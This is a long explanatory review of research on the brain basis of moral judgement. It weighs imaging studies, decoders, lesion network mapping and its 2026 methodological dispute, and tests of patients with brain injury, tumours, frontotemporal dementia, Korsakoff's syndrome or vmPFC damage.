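Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011), in *Is Morality Unified?*, asked whether different kinds of wrongdoing engage the same brain areas. They wrote short stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, along with neutral ones, and tested them on 75 people. They kept a moral story only if at least 80% of these people put it in the intended category, no more than 20% put it in either of the others, and between 30% and 70% called the act wrong. The last condition let them compare "wrong" with "not wrong" verdicts on similar material. Then 38 people read 14 stories of each type in the scanner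 and judged each act.

Compared with neutral stories, the harmful acts that participants condemned produced more activity in areas used to understand and imagine movements. Dishonest acts did so in the TPJ and other areas linked to mentalising, and disgusting acts in the amygdala and other areas linked to emotion. Only one cluster responded to all three, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (DMPFC), which lies above the vmPFC on the inner face of the frontal lobes. It contained 28 voxels, about three-quarters of a cubic centimetre, and the minimum for counting a cluster was 25. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants thought were *not* wrong. The researchers suspect that it helps people think about others or deal with ambiguity, since the moral stories were ambiguous by design and the neutral ones were not.

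This is good evidence against a single area that responds whenever someone reads about wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence against a common process for judging wrongness. Participants also had to say whether the act was wrong after the neutral stories, so the subtraction would have removed the activity of any process that runs whenever people ask themselves that question. The direct comparison of "wrong" with "not wrong" verdicts found no significant differences, but the researchers say they had too little data to detect subtle ones. The three kinds of story also differed in wording and in how much emotion they aroused, and that alone could produce different activity.

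Two of Parkinson's co-authors, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley, have argued against unity on broader grounds. They considered six features that might unite all moral judgements and distinguish them from other judgements: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. They concluded that none of the six does so. Harm does not seem to be the shared content, for instance, because Haidt's participants condemned the brother and sister even without it. They infer that scientists should not generalise from a few kinds of moral judgement, such as verdicts on trolley cases, to morality as a whole.

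Greene and Young agree that no single mechanism is common to all moral processes, but argue that these processes form a real category because they share a function, which is to make cooperation possible. They compare morality to vehicles. Sailing boats, bicycles and nuclear submarines have no internal part in common, but they all carry people or things around. The disagreement makes little difference to what an alteration would do, because removing the pedals disables a bicycle and has no effect on a submarine, whether or not "vehicle" is a good category.

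### Shared areas with different patterns

Parkinson's team mostly compared how strongly each part of the brain responded. Two tasks can produce the same average response in an area but different patterns across its voxels. Suppose three neighbouring voxels respond to a story about cheating with strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and to a story about betrayal with 1, 3 and 2. Both responses average 2, so comparing averages shows no difference. Multivariate pattern analysis, which uses the whole pattern, can distinguish the stories.

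Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, measured both the strength and the pattern of brain activity in 64 people as they judged breaches of Haidt's moral foundations and of ordinary social conventions. Moral breaches of every kind engaged the core areas for mentalising more than unconventional behaviour did. Each foundation also had its own pattern of activity, spread across the cortex. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Hopp did the research, an algorithm could reliably identify from a person's brain activity which foundation they were judging. The patterns also differed between liberals and conservatives, which suggests that experience shapes them.

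Hopp takes this to mean that the theories of one moral system and of several are compatible. The shared areas undermine the strongest claim for separate moral systems. The distinct patterns are harder to interpret, because an algorithm could probably also distinguish stories about dogs from stories about cars using brain activity, and that would not imply that the brain has a separate system for dogs. A pattern specific to purity might reflect the judgement that an act is impure, or just the thought of sex and dirt. The data do not show whether a person could lose one pattern and keep the others.

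### Decoding how wrong an act seems

*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, a later preprint by Hopp, Youk and colleagues, examines the verdict of a moral judgement rather than its topic. It covers 151 people in four datasets, two from Santa Barbara, one from Duke University and one from Amsterdam. Participants rated how wrong various acts were, and the researchers built a decoder to predict the ratings from brain activity.

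A linear decoder multiplies the activity *x* in each voxel by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

predicted rating = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Training means searching for weights that bring the decoder's predictions close to people's ratings. Because there are far more voxels than ratings, some set of weights will always fit the training data well, even if the data are noise. Researchers therefore have to test the decoder on ratings they did not use for training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the trials into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Hopp and colleagues used this method for decoders trained on one participant at a time. For group-level decoding, they trained on the first 64 people and then applied the same weights to three new groups.

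| Group | People | Moral decoder: correlation with ratings | Moral decoder: typical error | Negative-emotion decoder: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (Santa Barbara) | 64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Validation (Santa Barbara) | 30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Replication (Duke) | 27 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Generalisation (Amsterdam) | 30 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.22 |

The correlations fall as the decoder is tested on people and scanners less like those it was trained on, but they stay well above zero. Its errors are large. At Duke, it did hardly better than always answering 2.5 on the four-point scale, which would give a typical error of about 1.12 if all four ratings were equally common.

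The decoder was much better at ranking one person's judgements, with average correlations within a person of at least 0.80 in every group. Correlation can be high even when the predicted ratings are inaccurate. For example, if a person's ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the decoder predicts 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7, the correlation is 0.99 but the typical error is 0.96. So the decoder is good at detecting which of two acts someone finds worse, but poor at detecting how bad they think either act is.

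The researchers also checked whether the decoder had just learned to detect unpleasantness. An existing decoder for negative emotion, trained on people looking at pictures, predicted moral ratings less well (see table), and one for disgust did worse still. The moral decoder could not predict how negative or disgusting people found pictures (correlations of 0.04 and 0.03), perhaps partly because it was trained on written stories. When the researchers retrained it without the occipital lobe, where most visual processing happens, its performance barely changed.

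The strongest evidence for a shared code comes from comparing a decoder trained on all kinds of wrongdoing with decoders trained on one kind each. The general decoder's predictions correlated with each person's ratings at 0.77 to 0.90 for every kind of moral breach, but only 0.20 for breaches of social convention. The specialised decoders usually did worse even on their own topic, though they presumably had fewer examples to learn from. A decoder trained on physical harm predicted the wrongness of impure acts (0.57) better than the wrongness of physical harm (0.36), which is hard to explain if the brain has entirely separate systems for harm and purity.

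However, the code did not track every kind of wrongness equally well. When the researchers compared its responses to individual stories with the stories' average ratings, it tracked the wrongness of impure acts in all four groups, but the correlation ranged from −0.37 to 0.69 for disloyalty and from −0.25 to 0.58 for disrespect to authority. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and all lived in the United States or the Netherlands, so the data provide little evidence about whether the code is universal.

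The decoder can give a large weight to a voxel that has nothing to do with morality, so its weights do not show where the brain computes wrongness. For example, voxel A's signal might be the sum of perceived wrongness and an irrelevant fluctuation caused by breathing, while voxel B's signal is only the fluctuation. If wrongness is 3 and the fluctuation is 2, the signal is 5 in A and 2 in B. The best decoder subtracts B from A to recover the 3, so B gets a large weight. Hopp and colleagues therefore converted the weights into a second map that shows which voxels vary with the prediction. The two maps largely agreed, and both covered many areas on the brain's surface and deep inside it. This supports Young and Dungan's "everywhere", and adds that activity across all those areas varies with the verdict.

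### Dilemmas and plain wrongs

The findings may also depend on the task. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, combined 50 articles, of which 22 used dilemmas such as the footbridge case and 28 used simpler material, such as a killing for money. They replaced the coordinates of each activity peak in each experiment with a small cloud of probability, to allow for imprecision, and looked for places where the clouds overlapped more than they would by chance.

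They report a common core that includes the DMPFC, the vmPFC, the TPJ on both sides and the precuneus, which lies towards the back of the inner face of each hemisphere. The core is probably smaller, because only the DMPFC, the TPJ and the precuneus, and not the vmPFC, reached significance when they analysed the dilemma experiments separately.

The TPJ and the DMPFC responded more to dilemmas, and the vmPFC and the right temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe) responded more to plain wrongs. Fu and colleagues suggest that dilemmas require more mentalising and conflict management, and that plain wrongs depend more on quick, emotional evaluation. But 28 of the 30 dilemma comparisons asked what the participant would do, while 24 of the 32 others asked about somebody else's conduct. The control tasks also differed, and only the simpler material included good deeds. When the researchers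 restricted the comparison to bad acts, no area responded more to dilemmas. The evidence for the core is therefore much better than the evidence that dilemmas and plain wrongs engage different areas.

The suggestion about mentalising and emotion is also a reverse inference, from activity in a brain area back to a mental process. Its strength depends on what else activates the area. Suppose an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve mentalising and 40% of tasks that do not, and that before seeing the scan we thought a task was as likely to involve mentalising as not. Activity in the area then raises the probability of mentalising from 50% to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

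In 2001, Greene and his colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge case increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the medial parietal cortex and the TPJ, which researchers then associated with emotion. These areas make up most of what researchers now call the default mode network, which people also use to remember the past and to imagine scenes that are not in front of them. Greene and Young accept that imagining the scene explains the activity better than emotion as such, so the same scans are now evidence for a different component of moral judgement.

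### Moral and perceptual choices about the same pictures

Moral and non-moral tasks usually differ in many ways. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Ruida Zhu and colleagues removed many of these differences by using the same pictures for both. Participants saw two pictures and, depending on a letter on the screen, chose either the one that showed the worse moral violation or the one that covered more of the background. The researchers defined conflict as 100 minus the difference between the two pictures, so severity ratings of 80 and 70 give a conflict of 90, while 80 and 20 give 40.

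The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which, as in psychological value theory, people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer. The same version of the model best fitted both moral choices and choices about size, with evidence accumulating more slowly when conflict is high and the threshold staying constant. People who were cautious in their moral choices also tended to be cautious about size, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two thresholds.

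As moral conflict rose, activity increased in the DLPFC, the DMPFC and the back part of the right TPJ. As perceptual conflict rose, activity increased in visual areas and decreased in a neighbouring part of the right TPJ, nearer the front. No area responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. However, slow responses were accompanied by activity in much the same areas in both tasks.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that moral choices have their own neural implementation, shaped by the pressures of living in groups. The experiment shows that moral and perceptual choices can share an algorithm without sharing brain tissue, so an alteration could in principle affect one kind of choice and spare the other. But the perceptual task, judging the area of a picture, involves no thought about people. Deciding which of two pictures shows the more embarrassed person would require mentalising without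 any moral verdict, and it might well engage the same part of the TPJ. The results therefore fit a general system for social thinking as well as they fit a specifically moral one. Even in this experiment, the DMPFC did not respond significantly more strongly to moral conflict than to perceptual conflict.

### Why an active area may not be a necessary one

Even if the DMPFC always becomes active when people condemn an act, they might still condemn it without the DMPFC. The activity could reflect something that follows the verdict, such as thinking about what the offender deserves, and the blood signal is too slow to reliably distinguish activity just before a verdict from activity just after it. Or other areas might compensate for the loss of the DMPFC. Imaging can also miss a necessary area, because an area that both tasks need equally will not show up in the comparison between them.

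A change in a verdict also does not guarantee a change in conduct, and most of these participants were rating fictional acts. A few experiments have scanned people while they made choices with real consequences. In one that Greene and Young describe, activity in the striatum reflected the reduced value of money that participants earned at other people's expense, and signals from the DLPFC appeared to modulate that activity. This is closer to moral behaviour, but the finding is a correlation, so it does not show whether people with a less active DLPFC would hurt others for less money.

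Imaging can produce predictions that other methods can test. Parkinson and colleagues expect that damage to the DMPFC would change moral judgements, but only by impairing general abilities such as mentalising and coping with ambiguity. If they are right, the same patients should also struggle with ambiguous social situations that don't involve morality. Testing this requires people whose DMPFC has changed, just as studies of patients with vmPFC damage have tested whether that area is necessary.

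## Changes of conduct after brain injury and in dementia

Strokes, tumours, head injuries and dementia provide some evidence about how people behave when parts of the brain stop working. Doctors and families can observe a patient's conduct at home and at work for years. But researchers cannot choose who suffers the damage or where in the brain it occurs, and hardly anyone measures a patient's conduct beforehand.

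### Phineas Gage and patient EVR

In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through the head of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont. The rod entered below his left cheekbone and came out through the top of his skull. Gage survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, reported that the once capable and well-liked foreman had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Marazziti and colleagues write that the case demonstrated "unequivocally" that moral judgement requires specific brain systems.

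The case of Phineas Gage is much weaker evidence of moral change than popular accounts suggest. Harlow, the doctor who treated him, published his fullest account in 1868, twenty years after the accident and eight years after Gage's death, and relied on Gage's family for the later part of the story. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan found that later writers had turned Gage into a drunken, boastful drifter with little support from the original records. Macmillan also pointed out that Gage spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile. He had to look after horses, deal with passengers and keep to a timetable, so the worst of the changes may have faded. Harlow described Gage's manners and planning, but he did not test his moral judgement and reported no crimes.

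The location of the damage is also uncertain, because nobody examined Gage's brain after his death and researchers have worked from his skull. A reconstruction from 1994 put the damage in the vmPFC on both sides, while later ones confined it to the left frontal lobe. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* adds that the rod cut several long-distance connections. One was the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the front of the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye sockets. If the injury did change Gage's character, the cause may have been the loss of a connection.

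A better-documented case is EVR, a successful accountant whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. When EVR was 35, surgeons removed a tumour along with much of the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. He remained highly intelligent, but he could not keep a job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social and moral knowledge. EVR could suggest ways of handling awkward situations, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people.

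This is a single dissociation between moral knowledge and conduct. It fits the idea that people need something besides knowledge to behave well, such as a feeling that makes one option matter more than another. But the tests gave EVR a clearly stated problem and time to think, whereas in daily life people have to notice problems for themselves while doing other things. A mild general impairment might therefore show up only in daily life. EVR's failures also mostly harmed him and his family, and they look more like terrible decisions than callousness, so Saver and Damasio's label, "acquired sociopathy", suggests more than the case shows.

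### The tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who had started collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew that this was wrong and tried to hide it. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him because he kept propositioning people there. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a severe headache, and a scan showed a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex.

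After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and eventually went home. Months later the headaches came back and he started secretly collecting pornography again. A new scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and after surgeons removed it the urges subsided again.

A reversal like this is much stronger evidence than a single change for the worse. If someone's conduct deteriorates once, anything else that happened around that time might explain it, such as a divorce, heavy drinking or the onset of a mental illness. Relatives may also remember the person as better than they were. But in the teacher's case, a rival cause would have had to appear, disappear, reappear and disappear again along with the tumour. The relapse is especially informative because it began before anyone knew the tumour was back.

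The case still has weaknesses. Fear of prison could have contributed to the first recovery, and the doctors relied partly on the patient's own account of his urges. The tumour was large and pressed on more than one area, and it also impaired his ability to write and copy drawings. He had been interested in pornography since his youth, though he denied any earlier attraction to children. The tumour may therefore have weakened his control over an existing interest rather than created a new one, as John Hughlings Jackson's hierarchical view would predict.

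In most famous cases, the change in conduct was never reversed. Charles Whitman killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, and his autopsy revealed a small tumour pressing on his amygdala. According to *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 review, most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a connection between the tumour and the killings.

### From scattered lesions to one network

EVR and Whitman had damage in different places, which is hard to explain if moral conduct depends on one area. One possible explanation is that an injury also disturbs distant areas that normally work with the damaged one. Lesion network mapping is a method for finding areas that many different lesions (areas of damaged tissue) might disturb in this way.

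1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion from a published scan onto a standard map of the brain.
2. They take scans of many healthy people at rest, average the signal across the voxels that the lesion would cover, and correlate this average with the signal in every other voxel. Areas whose signals rise and fall together have a positive functional connection. If one tends to rise when the other falls, the connection is negative.
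3. They combine the results from all the healthy people into one map for each lesion and keep only the strongest connections.
4. They overlay the maps and count how many of the lesions connect to each voxel.
5. They compare the result with maps of lesions that caused other symptoms. This is the specificity test.

The method does not require anyone to scan the patients' brain activity. It estimates which areas a lesion would normally have been connected to.

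*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 17 published cases. The case reports documented that 15 of the patients had not committed crimes before the lesion, and the other two stopped committing crimes after doctors treated their lesions. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder.

No area was damaged in every patient. Nine lesions were in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal cortex, three in or around the amygdala, three in the outer front part of the temporal lobe, and two elsewhere. At least seven did not reach the vmPFC or the orbitofrontal cortex. But all 17 had positive connections to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 had them to the vmPFC. Fifteen had negative connections to the DLPFC. This pattern of connections distinguished them from 63 lesions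 that had caused four other neurological syndromes.

Darby's team then compared the lesions' connections with areas that other scanning experiments had linked to particular mental processes. The lesions were connected to areas active in moral decisions, decisions about value and mentalising, but not to areas linked to empathy or cognitive control. The lesions also had positive connections to areas that were active in Greene's experiments on sacrificial dilemmas when people refused to cause harm up close, and negative connections to areas that were active when people gave utilitarian responses.

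A second group of 23 patients, whose lesions might not have preceded their crimes, produced nearly identical results. Twenty were prisoners whose lesions doctors had found incidentally. The second result makes it less likely that the first, from 17 patients, was due to chance. It is weaker evidence of causation, since the original case reports often mentioned these lesions because their authors suspected a link.

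In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, Graeme Fairchild also questioned the order of events. People who behave recklessly, he pointed out, are more likely to injure their brains, for instance by fighting or driving while drunk. Violence after a tumour is therefore more convincing than violence after a head injury as evidence that brain damage changes conduct. Seena Fazel added that a trait such as impulsivity could cause both the injury and the crime, and that doctors seldom publish a case in which a lesion had no interesting effect.

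These doubts apply to a good part of the sample. *The origins of evil*, a later analysis of the same 17 lesions, counts six tumours and six traumatic injuries. It also found that the antisocial behaviour appeared on average nine years after the lesion, with wide variation. The delay need not count against a causal link, since some patients were injured in childhood and could hardly have committed adult crimes at once. But many other things can happen to a person in nine years, so the before-and-after comparison is much weaker than in the case of the teacher.

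### The right uncinate fasciculus

Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues studied which connections between brain regions are damaged in people who begin committing crimes after a brain injury. As Kelley (2025) reports in *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury And Criminal Behavior*, they compared 17 such people with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. The damage associated with crime most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, including when they considered only violent crimes.

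The result suggests a reason why lesions in different places might have similar effects. The uncinate fasciculus connects the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe, and most of the lesions Darby studied were in or near one end of it. Damage to either end, or to the tract itself, could prevent information about emotion from influencing decisions. If so, the component that matters is the connection between these regions.

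However, the 17 patients are probably the same people that Darby's team studied. Both teams studied 17 patients, took their cases from the medical literature and required the crimes to follow the lesion, and researchers at Vanderbilt University, where Darby works, collaborated on both projects. If so, the second study reanalyses the same cases, and the two findings should not count as independent support for each other.

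Filley (2026), one of Kletenik's co-authors, argues in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* that the result is more definitive than earlier findings about this tract because the patients offended only after their injuries. This is an advantage over scans of prisoners, whose brains might have differed for many reasons, but it does not remove possible bias in which patients are reported in the literature. Filley also says that many people with damage to the tract never commit violent crimes, and that most offenders have no such damage.

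### The 2026 dispute over lesion network mapping

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method has a basic flaw. They had noticed that its maps for very different conditions, including migraine, addiction, schizophrenia and stuttering, looked much alike.

Their explanation is mathematical. Suppose we divide the brain into regions and record the strength of the connection between every pair of regions in healthy people in a large table, *C*. Each row of *C* lists one region's connections to all the others. If each patient has a lesion in one region, the procedure amounts to picking out one row per patient and averaging them. For *S* patients, the value of the final map at region *r* is

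map(*r*) = (*C*₁ᵣ + *C*₂ᵣ + … + *C*ₛᵣ) ÷ *S*

where *C*₁ᵣ is the connection between the first patient's damaged region and *r*, and so on. Every study uses much the same table. If the lesions are scattered widely, the average of the chosen rows approaches the average of all the rows. The map then shows which regions are well connected in everyone, whatever the patients' symptoms were.

Here is an invented example with two conditions and two patients in each. The damage is in four different places.

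| Damaged region | Connection to a hub | Connection to region Y | Connection to region Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1, patient A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Condition 1, patient B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Condition 1, average** | **0.45** | **0.15** | **0.05** |
| Condition 2, patient C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Condition 2, patient D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Condition 2, average** | **0.45** | **0.10** | **0.10** |

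The four patients have quite different connections, but the averages are similar, and both conditions seem to involve the hub. A researcher who looked at only one condition might conclude that the hub causes it.

Van den Heuvel's team re-analysed 102 of the published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled a plain map of how well connected each region is. They also took a map that Darby, Fox and others had published for disorders of free will and replaced the real lesions with randomly placed ones. Across 1,000 repetitions, the typical correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how they placed the lesions. The published maps still differed from one another, with a moderate average correlation of 0.40.

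Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of the method's leading users, defended it by appealing to specificity tests. Fox was also senior author on the 2018 criminality study. The table shows why their defence is reasonable. Subtracting the average for condition 2 from the average for condition 1 cancels the hub and leaves +0.05 for region Y and −0.05 for region Z. These remaining values depend on how the lesions for the two conditions differ.

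Van den Heuvel's team had considered this defence and judged the tests too easy to pass. They simulated sets of 50 lesions with varying overlap, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With an overlap of only 0.16, 64% of the sets gave a significant result on both the ordinary test and the specificity test. Above 0.25, about 97% did. They also compared 78 of the real maps with maps of random lesions, and 70 failed to reach even a lenient standard of significance.

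Both arguments have some force. A map that passes a specificity test shows that the lesions causing one symptom tend to be in different places from those causing others, but not that the areas connected to the lesion sites have stopped working properly, because the method does not measure those areas in patients.

The criminality map has passed a stricter test than the original one. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared all 40 of Darby's lesions with 716 lesions that caused other symptoms, and the connections still differed. But the paper also shows that such maps correspond only loosely to behaviour. It covers 61 patients who became aggressive after a lesion, 29 of them also in Darby's sample. Forty-seven of the 61 had lesions connected to the vmPFC. Of these, 25 had committed crimes and 22 had not, yet both groups shared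 the connections to the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. The map for these 47 patients most resembled the connections of lesions that cause confabulation, in which people sincerely report false memories.

The dispute also weakens the claim that the lesions affect moral and value-based decisions but not cognitive control. Van den Heuvel's team point out that when lesions cluster, the map mostly reproduces the network that contains them, along with negative connections to the networks that normally oppose it. Most of Darby's lesions were in or near areas that are active during moral judgement, so we should expect positive connections to "moral" areas and negative ones to the DLPFC from their location alone. Darby's team did not test the patients and acknowledge that nobody knows whether the patients' moral decisions were abnormal. The best-supported part of the finding is therefore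 that most of the reported lesions were in the medial and orbital frontal cortex or the front and inner parts of the temporal lobe.

### How many injured people offend

Case reports start with people who offended and look back at their brains. To find out how often people with a particular lesion offend, researchers would have to start with everyone who has it and count the offenders. Suppose 1,000 people have damage in Darby's network and journals describe 17 who committed crimes. Those 17 reports would look the same whether 20 or 900 of the 1,000 had offended.

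The available figures suggest that most patients with brain injury do not become violent or commit crimes. According to Darby and colleagues, violence or crime occurs in about 9% of patients with traumatic brain injury and 14% of patients with frontal lobe injury. In the Science Media Centre comments, Huw Williams put the risk of crime after brain injury at about twice the usual level. *Searching for the neural causes of criminal behavior* (2018), a commentary on Darby's paper, describes the effect of such lesions as not very consistent and not at all reliable, because only a small fraction of patients offend, wherever the damage is.

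The figure for frontal injuries can't be applied directly to Darby's network, because the network includes only parts of the frontal lobes. In *Mapping brain lesions for clues to criminal behavior* (Harvard Gazette, 2017), Fox said that the percentage for the network was unknown and that a lesion outside it might still have something to do with a patient's crimes.

The low rates of crime show that damage to these areas is not enough by itself to make people criminals. Upbringing, personality, alcohol, support from other people and compensation by undamaged areas could all affect the outcome. The other patients' moral behaviour may still have changed, because someone can become selfish or unreliable without breaking the law. EVR's life fell apart, but he did not become a criminal.

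### Frontotemporal dementia

Dementia clinics can supply the missing figure for what proportion of patients offend, because they follow patients whether or not they do. Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural variant typically changes a person's conduct and personality before it seriously affects memory. Darby and colleagues cite rates of criminal behaviour of 37–57% in this variant, and of 27–56% in a related condition that first destroys knowledge of what words mean. These rates are far higher than those for head injury, but they include shoplifting and traffic violations.

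Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, looked for a component that might explain this behaviour. They gave 23 patients with the behavioural variant and 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease a version of Crockett's task, in which people trade money against electric shocks to themselves or another person. The patients knew the shocks were imaginary.

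After adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability, harm aversion (κ) towards the other person was 0.33 lower in the frontotemporal group. A drop of that size, from 0.7 to 0.37, would lower the minimum payment a person accepts per shock from 2.33 units of money to about 0.59. But the patients' aversion to being shocked themselves was lower by almost the same amount, 0.32. They may have cared less about bad outcomes of any kind, or more about money, without any special loss of concern for others.

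Relatives, or in a few cases other informants, rated the severity of each patient's antisocial behaviour. Across both groups, patients with lower aversion to harming others broke more rules in non-aggressive ways but were no more aggressive, which is surprising for a task about hurting people. Phan's team suggest that aggression depends more on negative emotion and reactivity, which would make it separable from harm aversion. Lower harm aversion also went with less empathic concern and a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and orbitofrontal area. The relationship on the left was similar but just missed significance, so this is not good evidence that only the right side matters.

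Some of these links might reflect general differences between the two diseases, because the analysis combined them. Frontotemporal patients had lower harm aversion than Alzheimer's patients and far more antisocial behaviour (21 of 23 showed some, compared with 4 of 20). But the link between low harm aversion and callous traits persisted within the frontotemporal group alone. The findings are best treated as preliminary, because the study had 43 patients from one clinic and no healthy comparison group. They still address the question more directly than lesion maps do, because the researchers measured a component of moral behaviour, a brain area and everyday conduct in the same people.

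The link with empathic concern seems to conflict with Darby's finding that lesions linked to criminal behaviour are not connected to empathy areas, but the teams measured different things. Darby's team identified empathy areas from scanning experiments, while Phan's team asked relatives whether the patient cared about other people. A patient might stop caring because other people's welfare no longer affects their choices, even if the areas that respond to someone else's pain still work.

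In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives of frontotemporal patients were the most likely to feel that the patient was no longer the same person. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion predicted this feeling best, and memory loss had no measurable effect on it. The survey measured relatives' impressions rather than the patients' conduct, but these were people who had known the patient for decades. Their impressions suggest that frontotemporal dementia can alter a lasting moral disposition and not only cause a few bad acts.

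### Korsakoff's syndrome and conduct before the illness

Patients who behave badly after an illness may also have done so before it. This matters in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Vlot, Postma and Oudman (2023), in *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?*, asked 20 patients and 20 healthy people of similar age and education about 20 everyday wrongs, such as jumping a queue. Participants rated each act when done by themselves, a friend and a stranger, and explained their ratings.

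The patients said they would do an average of 5.2 of the 20 acts, compared with 2.1 for the healthy group. They judged the acts less harshly than the healthy group did when imagining themselves or a friend doing them, but the difference was not significant for a stranger. Their explanations were less mature on a scale that runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying personal principles.

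The researchers also asked about past offences, such as injuring someone with a weapon or dealing in drugs. The patients scored 6.5 out of a possible 24 and the healthy group 0.8. Patients who reported more offences were more willing to commit the everyday wrongs (a correlation of 0.64) and tended to reason less maturely. The patients' ability to recognise emotions and to switch between rules, both of which the syndrome impairs, was mostly unrelated to their moral answers. Vlot and colleagues conclude that the moral differences largely preceded the illness.

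That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The questionnaire asked about offences "throughout my life", so it did not strictly separate offences before the illness from later ones. The patients also had severe memory problems, although memories of early adulthood tend to survive best. The researchers had no access to criminal records. Years of heavy drinking could have affected both the patients' conduct and their brains long before the diagnosis. The same uncertainty affects any case of acquired criminality in which the only evidence of good conduct before the injury is a lack of recorded misconduct.

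## Controlled tests of patients with focal brain damage

Past conduct is hard to reconstruct, as the Korsakoff patients illustrate. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving patients and comparison groups the same task and measuring how they differ now. The most informative patients have focal damage, meaning damage to one known area. The better experiments compare them with both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Both patient groups have been through a serious illness and a long recovery, so if only the patients with damage in the area of interest respond unusually, the location of the damage is the likely reason.

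### Sacrificial dilemmas after vmPFC damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six adults with damage to the vmPFC on both sides, 12 patients with damage that spared areas linked to emotion, and 12 healthy people. The six had mostly normal intelligence, but their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that tracks arousal, did not rise normally when they saw emotional pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated their social emotions from interviews and relatives' reports, and found a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt in five of them.

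Participants read 50 scenarios and said whether they would carry out the proposed act. Eighteen involved no moral choice, 11 were "impersonal" moral scenarios in which the harm was indirect, as in the switch case, and 21 were "personal" ones in which the participant had to imagine harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case. The vmPFC patients differed from the other groups only in the personal scenarios, where they approved the act more often.

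The odds of approval are the chance of approving divided by the chance of refusing. Across the personal scenarios, these patients' odds were 2.81 times those of the healthy group and 3.30 times those of the other patients.

The whole effect came from 13 of the 21 scenarios. In the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of raising it, the vmPFC patients always refused, as did nearly everyone in the comparison groups. In the 13 harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the vmPFC patients approved more often than both comparison groups every time, with odds ratios of 4.70 and 5.38.

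Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the rules against harming people and for saving as many as possible. Only the first rule bears on abandoning the baby, so the patients refuse. In the harder cases the rules conflict, and without the feeling that normally makes the harm seem unthinkable, the patients choose the option that saves more people. Healthy raters found the two sets of scenarios equally emotional, so a simple difference in emotional intensity does not explain the pattern.

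Later work supports the link with emotion. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a 2012 review, two other research groups also found that patients with vmPFC damage approve such harms more often. Healthy people tend to be less willing to approve the harm when their skin response to a dilemma is stronger, while vmPFC patients approve it without producing that response beforehand.

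The restriction to personal harm has held up less well. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of experiments on patients with vmPFC damage, reports that later researchers found more utilitarian responses whether or not the harm was personal. The original study may have missed this because its impersonal set mixed cases like the switch with much milder ones, such as whether to keep the cash from a rich person's lost wallet.

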